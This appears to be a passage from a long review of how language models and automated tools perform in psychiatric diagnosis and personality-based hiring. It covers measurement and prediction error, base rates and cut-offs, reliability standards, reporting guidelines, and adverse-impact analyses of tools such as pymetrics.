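The clinicians and the model made different mistakes. Of the clinicians' 69 errors, 44 came from rating a symptom as present or absent when the interview contained too little information to tell. GPT-5.1 often rated symptoms as "not assessable" when the experts considered them absent, partly because it had only the text. Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as blunted affect and motor restlessness, depend on watching the patient, and GPT-5.1 got all nine wrong in the schizophrenia interview. But it also used "not assessable" more often than the clinicians for the other symptoms.

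These errors have different consequences. If a clinician records a symptom the patient doesn't have, it may contribute to a wrong diagnosis. Someone who sees a rating of "not assessable" at least knows to go back and ask, though staff in a busy clinic may not have time.

Because the errors differed, Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. They replaced each disputed rating with a random choice between the pair's two ratings, a board-certified clinician's rating, or GPT-5.1's rating. GPT-5.1 did better than the board-certified clinicians on depression and mania and worse on schizophrenia. In the mania interview, it raised accuracy on disputed items from 46% to 71%. If a pair disagreed on about a third of the items, this would raise their overall accuracy by roughly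 nine percentage points.

That would be a useful gain, but no clinician in the study saw GPT-5.1's ratings, and the simulation assumes that both members of a pair would accept them. Every error on which the two members agree would also remain. The comparison with board-certified clinicians is weak because only three of them rated the schizophrenia video.

Good overall scores can hide errors on single symptoms. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored a standard depression scale from interviews with ten acted patients. Its reliability for the total score was 0.97, compared with 0.99 for experts. But the experts reached perfect reliability on 11 individual items, while ChatGPT-4o did so on only two and tended to overestimate insomnia.

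### Diagnoses from hospital records

In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 patients from six Chinese psychiatric centres and asked for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases and partly in another 16.3%. Its accuracy was lower for adolescents (61%) than for people over 60 (79%).

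Only 86 of the patients had a main diagnosis in the category of adult personality and behavioural disorders. GPT-4 was exactly right for 59 of them, GPT-3.5 for 20 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus for 36. GPT-4 also overused the category. About 45% of the records it placed there belonged elsewhere, even when the researchers counted partly correct answers as correct.

A psychiatrist writing an admission note has already questioned the patient, decided what matters and described it in professional language. Sun and colleagues deleted the names of the admission diagnoses from the notes but left in medicines such as lithium, which strongly suggests bipolar disorder. They also excluded 2,896 records that were incomplete or had an unclear diagnosis, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The study therefore shows that a model can often turn a psychiatrist's description into the right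 label. It had no comparison group of clinicians, so it can't show whether 71.7% is a good result.

### Interviews conducted by AI

To replace more of the clinician's work, AI also has to ask the questions. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 interviewed 303 people online. It asked open questions, then went through the DSM-5 criteria for the disorder it had identified as likely. It then estimated the probability of nine disorders, none of them a personality disorder. Most participants found the interview very or extremely understanding and relevant.

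Sikström and colleagues report that, for most disorders, GPT-4 agreed with participants' existing diagnoses at least as well as standard questionnaires did. Its kappa ranged from 0.45 for generalised anxiety disorder to 0.90 for autism. However, these figures don't fit the article's other results. For depression, the article reports a kappa of 0.54, but also that GPT-4 recognised 74% of the people with the diagnosis and correctly cleared 45% of those without it. Those rates would give a kappa of at most about 0.2, however common depression was in the sample.

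Participants reported the diagnoses a clinician had once given them. Some may have misremembered, and the researchers couldn't rule out that a few told the chatbot their diagnosis.

A newer system, described in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), uses GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model in any of these studies. One AI agent interviews a person in Persian for up to 16 exchanges, using a notepad and the ICD-11 descriptions. A second agent reads the transcript and writes a report for an expert to review, listing possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. It can also decline to suggest any disorder. If the person mentions self-harm or another urgent danger, the first agent is supposed to stop the interview, show a referral message and alert a human.

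The researchers first tested the system on 81 patients simulated by a language model from real case records. Its first diagnosis matched the intended one exactly in 60.5% of cases, compared with 51.9% when they gave GPT-5.6 Terra simpler instructions and no tools. In an earlier check of the simulation, two psychologists interviewed 30 other patients simulated the same way, also with a limit of 16 exchanges, and named the intended diagnosis in 29 cases. This isn't a fair comparison because the cases were different, but it suggests that a skilled interviewer could learn more from these simulated patients than the software did.

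The full system then interviewed 49 human volunteers, and the simpler version interviewed 52. Two psychologists read the transcripts without seeing the AI's reports. The full system agreed with them in 79.6% of cases on whether the transcript supported suggesting any disorder, and the simpler version in 65.4%. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. The psychologists' judgement also depended on what the AI had asked. If it never asked about periods of unusually high energy, the AI and the psychologists could both miss a volunteer's bipolar disorder and still be counted as agreeing.

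These participants were research volunteers. Mohammadi and colleagues excluded 12 people from the analysis, including four whose interviews the safety check had ended early. But clinics also have to assess people in danger.

### Brief diaries

Some patients might find it easier to talk for a minute a day than to sit through a long interview. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 adults described the most significant event of their day in a short video, on about 15 days each. Wright and colleagues had already estimated Big Five scores from these diaries. In the 2026 study, six models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick) rated five domains of problematic personality that resemble the ICD-11 trait descriptors: negative affectivity, detachment,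 antagonism, disinhibition and anankastia. The researchers averaged the models' ratings.

The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the participants' own daily ratings, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61. This is close to the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others, and is a good result for about 15 minutes of talking, especially as the models had no access to the participants' questionnaire answers. The models tracked day-to-day changes within one person less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.28.

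The models' scores agreed less closely with clinical interviews, which doctoral trainees had conducted at the start of the study. The scores correlated with the interview ratings at 0.54 for negative affectivity, 0.32 for disinhibition and 0.28 for detachment, but below 0.15 for antagonism and anankastia. For those two traits, the participants' own daily ratings correlated no more strongly with the interview ratings. The models' disinhibition score correlated more strongly with interview ratings of negative affectivity (0.50) than with those of disinhibition, so it may partly measure general distress.

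The prompt told the models to respond as if they were the participant, so their agreement with self-reports is unsurprising. A clinician often has to judge what a patient doesn't notice or would rather not mention. Ringwald and colleagues think people seldom bring up hostile or immoral behaviour when they talk about their day, though they may admit to it when asked. A tool based on such diaries could overlook a man who treats his partners badly but blames them for every quarrel.

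The study correlated scores with symptom counts but did not test how many people with a personality disorder the diaries would identify. Its participants were aged 18 to 40 and recruited from the community, and about half had never had mental health treatment.

### What counts as the right answer

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) recounts a 1971 finding that American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews. In response, psychiatrists adopted explicit diagnostic criteria and structured interviews, but disagreement remains common. In a study by Lenz and colleagues, any two clinicians gave the same rating to only 65% of the symptoms, even though they had watched the same video and used the same definitions.

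Disagreement between clinicians limits what a test of diagnostic accuracy can show. Suppose two clinicians each judge 80% of patients correctly and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of patients. If researchers treat the first clinician's diagnoses as the truth, a tool that is always right will seem only 80% accurate, while a tool that copies all of that clinician's errors will seem perfect.

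Researchers can reduce the problem by using several experts. In Lenz and colleagues' study, three psychiatrists rated each video separately and then discussed it until they agreed, which took about three hours per video. This process removes most careless mistakes but not errors that the experts share. All three had contributed to the AMDP manual, so "accurate" here means rating as the manual's own specialists would. A discharge diagnosis, like those in the Chinese records, draws on days or weeks of observation but may repeat the admitting doctor's view.

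A self-report questionnaire is a much weaker standard. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide in Patient Narratives*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) had models read sentences that 1,064 Korean psychiatric patients had completed about themselves. GPT-4o correctly judged whether patients were depressed in 81% of cases, but the study counted patients as depressed if they scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire. Since 76% of them did, labelling everyone depressed would have been correct almost as often.

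A high score on a depression questionnaire shows that someone reports many symptoms, but grief, trauma or a physical illness can produce the same answers, and only further assessment can tell these apart from depression. Among the participants whose interviews Lin analysed, scores on a depression questionnaire correlated at 0.84 with scores on a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress. A model whose predictions matched the depression scores would almost inevitably match the post-traumatic stress scores too, so the match couldn't show which disorder it had detected. Personality disorders are harder still to assess from questionnaires, because patients' views of themselves may be part of the disorder.

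AI ratings of depression can vary widely with the model and how it is used. Lin made 880 automated raters by combining 11 open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with different prompts and scoring methods, and applied them all to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in depression scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Two raters that were reasonably good at ranking people by severity disagreed about whether to flag a person in 40% of cases. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

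Much of this disagreement arose because some raters gave everyone higher scores than other raters did. Lin found that adjusting each rater's cut-off using the questionnaire scores of 40 participants halved the disagreement, to 20%, and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. When the better raters each had to pick the same number of people, they differed from each other on 18% of participants but from the questionnaire on 24%. They evidently shared something that the questionnaire did not measure, which may have been a bias or an ability to detect signs of depression that participants hadn't reported. Only an independent clinical assessment could have shown which. The models were fairly small. Larger ones ranked people better, but their cut-offs were no better calibrated.

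A prospective trial could avoid part of this problem by comparing what happens to patients. Clinics could randomly assign new patients to an assessment with or without the software, then record how soon they received suitable treatment, how often clinicians revised the diagnosis and how the patients were doing a year later. Lenz and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both call for prospective studies, but there seem to be no published results yet from such a trial of AI diagnosis in psychiatric clinics.

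## How accurate a score must be for a decision about one person

Employers and clinicians make decisions about individuals using correlations that describe groups. Suppose the applicant for the shop job scores 65 for conscientiousness on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10. Her score may differ from her real level of conscientiousness because of measurement error. Her later performance may also differ from what the owners expected from the score, and this prediction error is usually much larger.

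### Measurement error

Classical test theory treats a score as the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average a person would get by taking the same test again and again without remembering it. The typical size of the error, the standard error of measurement, is

SD × √(1 − reliability).

The six-item scale in the earlier example had an estimated reliability of 0.72, so its standard error is 10 × √0.28 = 5.3 points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The 95% band around the applicant's score extends about 10 points either side, from 55 to 75. With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the band would extend about 6 points either side, from 59 to 71.

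Longer questionnaires are more precise, but precision increases slowly with length. Halving the band of 10 points would require a reliability of 0.93, or 31 items of the same quality instead of six. Comparing two applicants is harder still, because both scores contain error. For an employer to be reasonably sure that a difference isn't due to chance, the scores must differ by about 15 points at a reliability of 0.72, or about 9 at 0.90.

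High scores also tend to overestimate true scores, because the people at the top of a ranking include many whose errors happened to be positive. A better estimate of the applicant's true score is 50 + 0.72 × 15 = 60.8. *The Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test*, a study of norms for a memory test, rejects bands based on the standard error of measurement as inaccurate, especially at low reliabilities. One of the formulas it uses instead, SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), gives an error of 4.5 points here. If the owners interview only people above 60, the applicant has a 43% chance of having a true score below the cut-off, although she scored five points above it. With a reliability of 0.90, the chance would be 12%.

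Established questionnaires can be imprecise too. Uttl, Sikma and Tat (2025), in *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, examined a 344-item questionnaire that psychologists use in clinics, custody disputes and the screening of job applicants. Among 204 Canadian students, only five of its 22 scales reached a reliability of 0.90. According to the manual, a score of 57 on one scale is a sign that people are presenting themselves too favourably. But the 95% band around 57 runs from 47 to 67, which includes the average score of 50.

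Some automated scores are much less reliable. In Hickman and colleagues' repeated interviews, scores correlated at 0.70 for extraversion and 0.23 for emotional stability. On a scale with an SD of 10, those correlations give 95% bands of about 11 and 17 points either side of an applicant's score. With no assessment at all, the 95% band would be about 20 points either side of the average.

A vendor who publishes only a reliability figure leaves such calculations to the customer. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the American National Council on Measurement in Education, emphasises reporting error in the units of the scores that people use for decisions.

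### Prediction error

If a score correlates with an outcome at *r*, the typical error in predicting one person's outcome is

SD × √(1 − *r*²),

where SD is now the spread of the outcome. In the video-diary study by Ringwald and colleagues, AI ratings correlated with people's own daily ratings at 0.42 on average. On a scale with an SD of 10, the prediction error is then 9.1 points, and the 95% band is about 18 points either side. Without any information, the best guess for everyone would be the average, with a band of almost 20 points. The AI ratings reduce the uncertainty about one person by less than a tenth.

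Structured job interviews, which also have an estimated validity of 0.42, predict one person's performance no more precisely. For HireVue's competency scores, which have an average correlation of 0.24, the band extends about 19 points either side of the expected score. If the applicant scored 65 on such a test, her expected performance on a similar scale would be 50 + 0.24 × 15 = 53.6, and her actual performance would probably be between 35 and 73. A correlation would have to reach 0.87 to halve the band, and no selection method comes close.

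### What a weak prediction is worth to an employer

An employer who fills many posts can benefit from a test even if it is wrong about some applicants. The 1939 Taylor–Russell method estimates how many of the people hired will be suitable. It uses the correlation between test score and job performance, the share of applicants who are suitable, and the share the employer hires.

The method assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.24, half of the applicants would perform well enough to be suitable, and the employer hires the top 30% of scorers. By this method, 61 in 100 of those hired would be suitable, compared with 50 in 100 if the employer had drawn lots. The results for 1,000 applicants are as follows.

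| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 184 | 116 | 300 |
| Rejected | 316 | 384 | 700 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

This can be worth money. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a suitable manager earns the chain £10,000 a year more than an unsuitable one, and that scoring costs £30 per applicant. If the chain hires 20 managers from 67 applicants, it will get about 12 suitable ones instead of 10, and gain roughly £22,000 for every year they stay. Scoring all 67 would cost about £2,000, so the gain would exceed the cost even if a suitable manager earned the chain only £1,000 a year more.

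But the test misclassifies 432 of the 1,000 applicants, only 68 fewer than a lottery would. A suitable applicant has a 37% chance of getting the job, and an unsuitable one has a 23% chance. The chain profits from this difference over many hires, but each applicant gets only one decision.

The benefit depends on how selective the employer can be. The table shows the share of suitable people among those hired when half of all applicants are suitable.

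| Share of applicants hired | Correlation 0.24 | Correlation 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 79% |
| 30% | 61% | 70% |
| 80% | 53% | 56% |

An employer who has to hire 80% of applicants gains little from either test. An employer also gains less when most applicants are suitable. If 80% are suitable and the employer hires 30% of applicants using the weaker test, the share of suitable people rises only from 80% among applicants to 87% among those hired.

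Few employers hire by lottery, which is an easy standard to beat. HireVue's scores, with a corrected correlation of 0.31, would yield about 65 suitable people per 100 hired, compared with about 59 for unstructured interviews, whose corrected correlation is 0.19. Replacing the area manager's chat with the software would therefore add about six suitable people per 100 hired, less than half the gain over a lottery. The method also counts every offer as accepted and doesn't distinguish an adequate manager from an outstanding one.

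### Base rates and positive predictive value

Clinicians usually describe the accuracy of a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disorder whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disorder whom it clears. The man in the psychiatric clinic needs to know something else. If the test flags him, how likely is he to have the disorder? This is the positive predictive value, which also depends on the base rate:

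sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Suppose a test for personality disorder has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and a clinic gives it to 1,000 people.

| Base rate | People with the disorder | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
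| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |

At a base rate of 2%, the test gives far more false positives among the 980 people without the disorder than true positives among the 20 who have it. A vendor could truthfully call the test "90% accurate" in all three settings, but at the lowest base rate a program that cleared everyone would be 98% accurate. Negative results are much more dependable than positive ones. Even at a base rate of 20%, only 20 of the 740 people the test clears have the disorder.

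Base rates help explain why GPT-4 overused the category of personality and behavioural disorders in Sun and colleagues' hospital records. Fewer than 1% of the patients belonged in that category. GPT-4 probably put fewer than 1% of the other patients in it by mistake, which would be an excellent specificity, but these mistakes made up about 45% of the records it put there. With a specificity of 0.90, it would have wrongly put almost 1,000 patients in the category.

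Studies often include a far higher proportion of people with a disorder than a clinic would see. In the Polish study by Drożdż and colleagues, three of the seven narrators had borderline personality disorder, and 73% of the models' borderline diagnoses were correct. If the models made errors at the same rates in a clinic where 10% of patients had the disorder, about 28% of their borderline diagnoses would be correct. This is a rough illustration because the false positive rate comes from just four people.

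Base rates matter in hiring too. Uttl and colleagues criticise the test's cut-off of 57 for favourable self-presentation. That cut-off flagged 82% of 45 students whom the test's developer had told to impress an imagined employer, but also 30% of the ordinary adults in the comparison sample. If one applicant in five exaggerated and the same rates applied, about 59% of flagged applicants would be honest.

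False positives accumulate when a tool reports many scores. Uttl and colleagues recalculated the students' results using the group's own averages. On each scale, between 13% and 21% of students scored 60 or more, which the manual calls elevated, but 90% had an elevated score on at least one of the 22 scales. A clinician or recruiter who looks through a long profile for anything unusual will nearly always find something.

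Even a perfectly reliable score can mislead if it is compared with the wrong group. On the American norms from around 1990, which psychologists still use, 95% of the students had at least one elevated score. Their average anxiety score was 67, so a student with typical anxiety for the group would look unusually anxious. Most participants were women and all were taking introductory psychology at one university, so the figures may not apply to Canadians in general. Students may also be more distressed than they were 35 years ago, or more willing to admit it.

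### How costs determine the cut-off

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the clinic acts. The choice depends on the harm that each kind of error causes. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disorder, given his result. If a false positive costs *F* and a missed case costs *M*, flagging patients like him has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and clearing them has an average cost of *pM*. Flagging does less harm when

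*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the clinic uses a positive result only to invite the patient to a longer interview, and missing a disorder is nine times as bad as holding an unnecessary interview. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. A positive result from the test in the table justifies the interview at all three base rates, even at 2%, where the probability of a disorder is 16%.

If the clinic instead records the diagnosis and starts medication based on the test alone, a false positive might do three times as much harm as a missed case, particularly if the clinic will see the patient again soon. The threshold would then be 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, and a positive result would not be enough at any of the three base rates.

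The clinic can also move the cut-off. Suppose it tests 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disorder, and the scores of patients with and without it each follow a bell curve with an SD of 10. The original cut-off gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The last three columns show the weighted total of errors if a false positive counts as 1 and a missed case counts as 1, 9 or 30.

| Cut-off | Missed cases | False positives | Cost, miss = 1 | Cost, miss = 9 | Cost, miss = 30 |
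|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 4 | 196 | 200 | 232 | 316 |
| Original | 10 | 90 | 100 | 180 | 390 |
| 5 points higher | 22 | 34 | 56 | 232 | 694 |

The highest of these cut-offs is best if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, but the lowest is best if a missed case is 30 times as bad, as it might be when patients are at risk of suicide. Nobody can work out from the test data how bad each error is. Clinicians and patients have to judge that, and they may disagree.

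Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy across all cut-offs with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disorder scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC in this example is about 0.96 whichever cut-off the clinic chooses, so the clinic can't use it to decide between them.

In hiring, the number of vacancies often determines the cut-off. An employer that weighs costs instead will count the losses a bad manager causes but has little reason to count the income a suitable applicant loses by being turned away. The best cut-off for the employer may therefore be too strict from the applicants' point of view.

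Precision matters most near the cut-off, where a small error can change the decision. The *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (European Federation of Psychologists' Associations, 2025) advises reviewers to judge precision at the critical scores when they use item response theory, which estimates precision separately for each score level. A clinic could send people who score near the cut-off to an expert.

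A cut-off also needs to be tested on enough people from the relevant group. COTAN (2022), the Dutch committee that reviews psychological tests, rates research on a cut-off as insufficient if it includes fewer than 200 people. Lin's adjustment of AI depression ratings used only 40 people.

### Published thresholds for reliability

In his 1978 textbook, the psychologist Jum Nunnally set a minimum reliability of 0.90 for important decisions that depend on a person's exact score, and considered 0.95 desirable. He accepted 0.70 only for the early stages of research, where it saves time. Yet researchers often cite the book for the rule that 0.70 is good enough. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked this rule against Nunnally's text. They found 90 articles in 11 journals that cited the book, 40 of them for the 0.70 rule.

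COTAN is somewhat more lenient. For important decisions about individuals, it rates a reliability below 0.80 as insufficient and one above 0.90 as good. It defines important decisions as those that are essentially irreversible, at least in the short term, and that the person has little influence over, such as personnel selection and admission to clinical treatment.

EFPA considers internal consistency (agreement between a test's items) inadequate below 0.70, and reliability across repeated testing inadequate below 0.60. It raises both minimums by 0.10 for high-stakes decisions such as hiring. The last column of the table shows the measurement error that each minimum allows on a scale with a standard deviation of 10.

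| Standard for important decisions | Minimum reliability | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| Nunnally | 0.90 | 6 points either side |
| COTAN | 0.80 | 9 points either side |
| EFPA, internal consistency | 0.80 | 9 points either side |
| EFPA, repeated testing | 0.70 | 11 points either side |

By these standards, most of the automated personality scores tested so far are not reliable enough for hiring. Of the five traits in Hickman and colleagues' repeated interviews, only extraversion reached even 0.70. Neither of GPT-4's trait scores in Zhang and colleagues' study reached 0.70, although those interviews were at least seven months apart, long enough for people to change somewhat. EFPA applies its model to AI methods and does not exempt game-like tasks that record thousands of data points. Developers of these tasks still have to show that the same person would get a similar score on another occasion.

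The thresholds are only rough guides, as EFPA stresses. Taken literally, its extra 0.10 would raise the minimum for "excellent" internal consistency from 0.90 to a perfect 1.00. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to treat a test as precise enough for individuals because its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90, without considering the standard error of measurement.

A test's reliability depends on how much the people in the group differ. Suppose a test has a standard error of 4 points. In the general population, with a standard deviation of 10, its reliability is 1 − 16/100 = 0.84. Among shortlisted applicants, who are more alike and have a standard deviation of 6, it is 1 − 16/36 = 0.56. Each person's score is equally precise in both groups, but the test is much worse at distinguishing between the shortlisted applicants. An employer who relied on a vendor's figure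 from the general population would overestimate the test's reliability for the shortlist.

### Standards for reporting diagnostic AI

Clinics can calculate predictive values for their own patients only if researchers report enough detail. According to *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms appeared before any reporting guideline for AI existed, which made studies hard to judge and compare. Under STARD 2015, an older guideline for diagnostic tests in general, researchers should define the test and the reference standard, state when patients had each, and show how patients moved through the study.

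*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added a minimum set of reporting criteria for AI. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should describe the test's intended use and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. The intended use matters because many more false positives are acceptable in a test that chooses patients for an interview than in one that replaces the interview. A study can follow the guideline and still find that a tool performs badly.

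EFPA rates an AUC below 0.65 as inadequate and one of 0.90 or more as excellent, but tells reviewers to take the intended use and the base rate into account. It rates correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 with an outcome as adequate, a range that would include HireVue's 0.24. It also warns that a correlation of 0.20 can be very useful in some situations, while one of 0.40 may have little value in others. COTAN does not recommend a general value for sensitivity, specificity or the share of successful hires, because the base rate affects the results and what counts as high depends on the outcome.

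## Errors that fall on particular groups, and hiring tests that reveal a disability

Validation studies average accuracy over all participants, so a tool can do well overall and still make larger errors for people with a strong accent, a disability or a different first language. Some hiring tests may also reveal a disability that the employer isn't allowed to ask about.

### How a score can err more for one group

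A score is biased against a group if the group's members score lower than other people with the same level of the trait. A lower group average doesn't establish bias, since groups can differ in the trait itself.

In an automated video interview, errors can start with speech recognition. If the program misses some of an applicant's words because his accent is unfamiliar, his transcript will be too short and partly wrong. In Hickman and colleagues' models, more words raised the scores for extraversion and conscientiousness, so he would lose points on both. Longer words also raised the conscientiousness score, so a non-native speaker who chooses simpler words could lose points even with a perfect transcript.

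Those models also gave higher extraversion scores to people who spoke louder and faster and whose smiling varied more. Deafness can affect a person's voice, and a stroke can weaken one side of the face, without making the person less sociable. HireVue's competency models use only the transcript, which avoids errors from analyzing voice and face but not errors from speech recognition.

Training labels can carry prejudice into the scores. If the people who rate the training interviews regard foreign accents as a sign of incompetence, a model may learn to give applicants with those accents lower scores. Checking the model against similar raters won't reveal this bias, because those raters share it. The company pymetrics used current employees as its standard instead of ratings. But if a company's managers come mostly from one group, and that group plays the games a little differently, applicants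 from other groups will resemble the managers less.

Culture affects what counts as a good answer. An applicant who has learned to credit her team for a success may seem less driven than one who takes the credit himself. Language models may also have learned unfavourable associations. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* cites research by Sam Brandsen of Duke University, in which models gave "I have autism" more negative connotations than "I am a bank robber". The research concerned associations between phrases, not interview scores, but it suggests that mentioning a diagnosis to a chatbot may be risky for an applicant.

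Even a small error can exclude many people if the cut-off is high. An example would be a test with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, where faulty transcripts lower the score of everyone with a certain accent by 3 points.

| Cut-off | Other applicants who pass | Applicants with the accent who pass | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
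| 60 | 16% | 10% | 0.61 |

Within each group, the scores would correlate with job performance as strongly as before, so a validation study that reports only a correlation could easily miss the problem.

### The four-fifths test

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, assesses outcomes by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Adverse impact means that this impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference between the two rates is statistically significant.

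Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses a warehouse job and a finance job to explain why it matters whether the test is applied to each job separately or to all jobs together. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.83 |
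| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 220 of 400 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |

The finance job fails the test, but the pooled figures pass because the warehouse job's results partly offset the finance job's. Passing on the pooled figures does not help Black applicants for the finance job.

To check whether the difference in the finance job could be due to chance, one calculates

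*z* = difference in rates / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. Here *z* is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, well above the required 1.96. With only 20 applicants from each group and the same rates, *z* would be about 1.3, and the difference wouldn't count as adverse impact.

### Adverse impact in pymetrics' recommendations

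Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to the records of pymetrics, whose classifiers compare applicants' gameplay with that of current employees. The records cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio, 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, passes the test. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found no cause for concern.

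The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is necessary because some of the hundreds of tests will be significant by chance. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82. The main result, adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of positions, covers only the 772 of 1,746 positions that had enough data.

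The 82 positions attracted almost 40,000 applications from Black people, 26% of all applications from that group, and 31% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. For Asian people, the flagged positions attracted about 115,000 applications, or 15%. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group for these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed. The researchers found adverse impact by sex much less often, against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

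Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people and positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low.

These differences arose even though the games didn't ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint on adverse impact. A model can meet that constraint for the players used to develop it and still fail to meet it for later applicants, which may be what happened here.

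The study found unequal outcomes, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the scores were less accurate for Black applicants, because they had no data on anyone's ability or performance. They also couldn't tell whether a fairer tool would have served the employers equally well. In US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

In their summary for Stanford HAI, the researchers write that the tools "increase racial bias". That goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't compare the recommendations with what recruiters would have decided about the same applicants. They cite an earlier experiment with fictitious résumés, which found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two studies' methods differ too much to conclude from the 11% and 7% figures that the games are worse than ordinary screening.

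The data end in December 2022, a few months after pymetrics changed owners, so they don't show how its current models perform. An undated audit summary from Harver, which now owns pymetrics, gives an impact ratio of 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.99 for women, based on about 283,000 applicants. In the older data, a position received 2,404 applications on average, so the summary probably combines many positions. If so, it could hide the same kind of differences that the earlier pooled analysis hid.

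### Rejection by many employers

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who made four applications in the pymetrics data were rejected all four times. If the decisions were independent and every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). The researchers' own baseline is more exact because it uses each position's actual rejection rate, and complete rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications.

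Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed every time, compared with about 0.02% expected if each decision were independent and made at the average failure rate. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on almost 36,000 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so they could not have failed repeatedly.

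The main cause is probably that pymetrics reused each person's gameplay for 330 days and that many of its models weighted the same features similarly. Some companies shared an identical model, but very few people applied to two companies with the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely, by having 495 models score the same 939 applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, though passing only meant that a recruiter might look at the application. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers then limited the choice to jobs connected to an applicant's own by shared applicants. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

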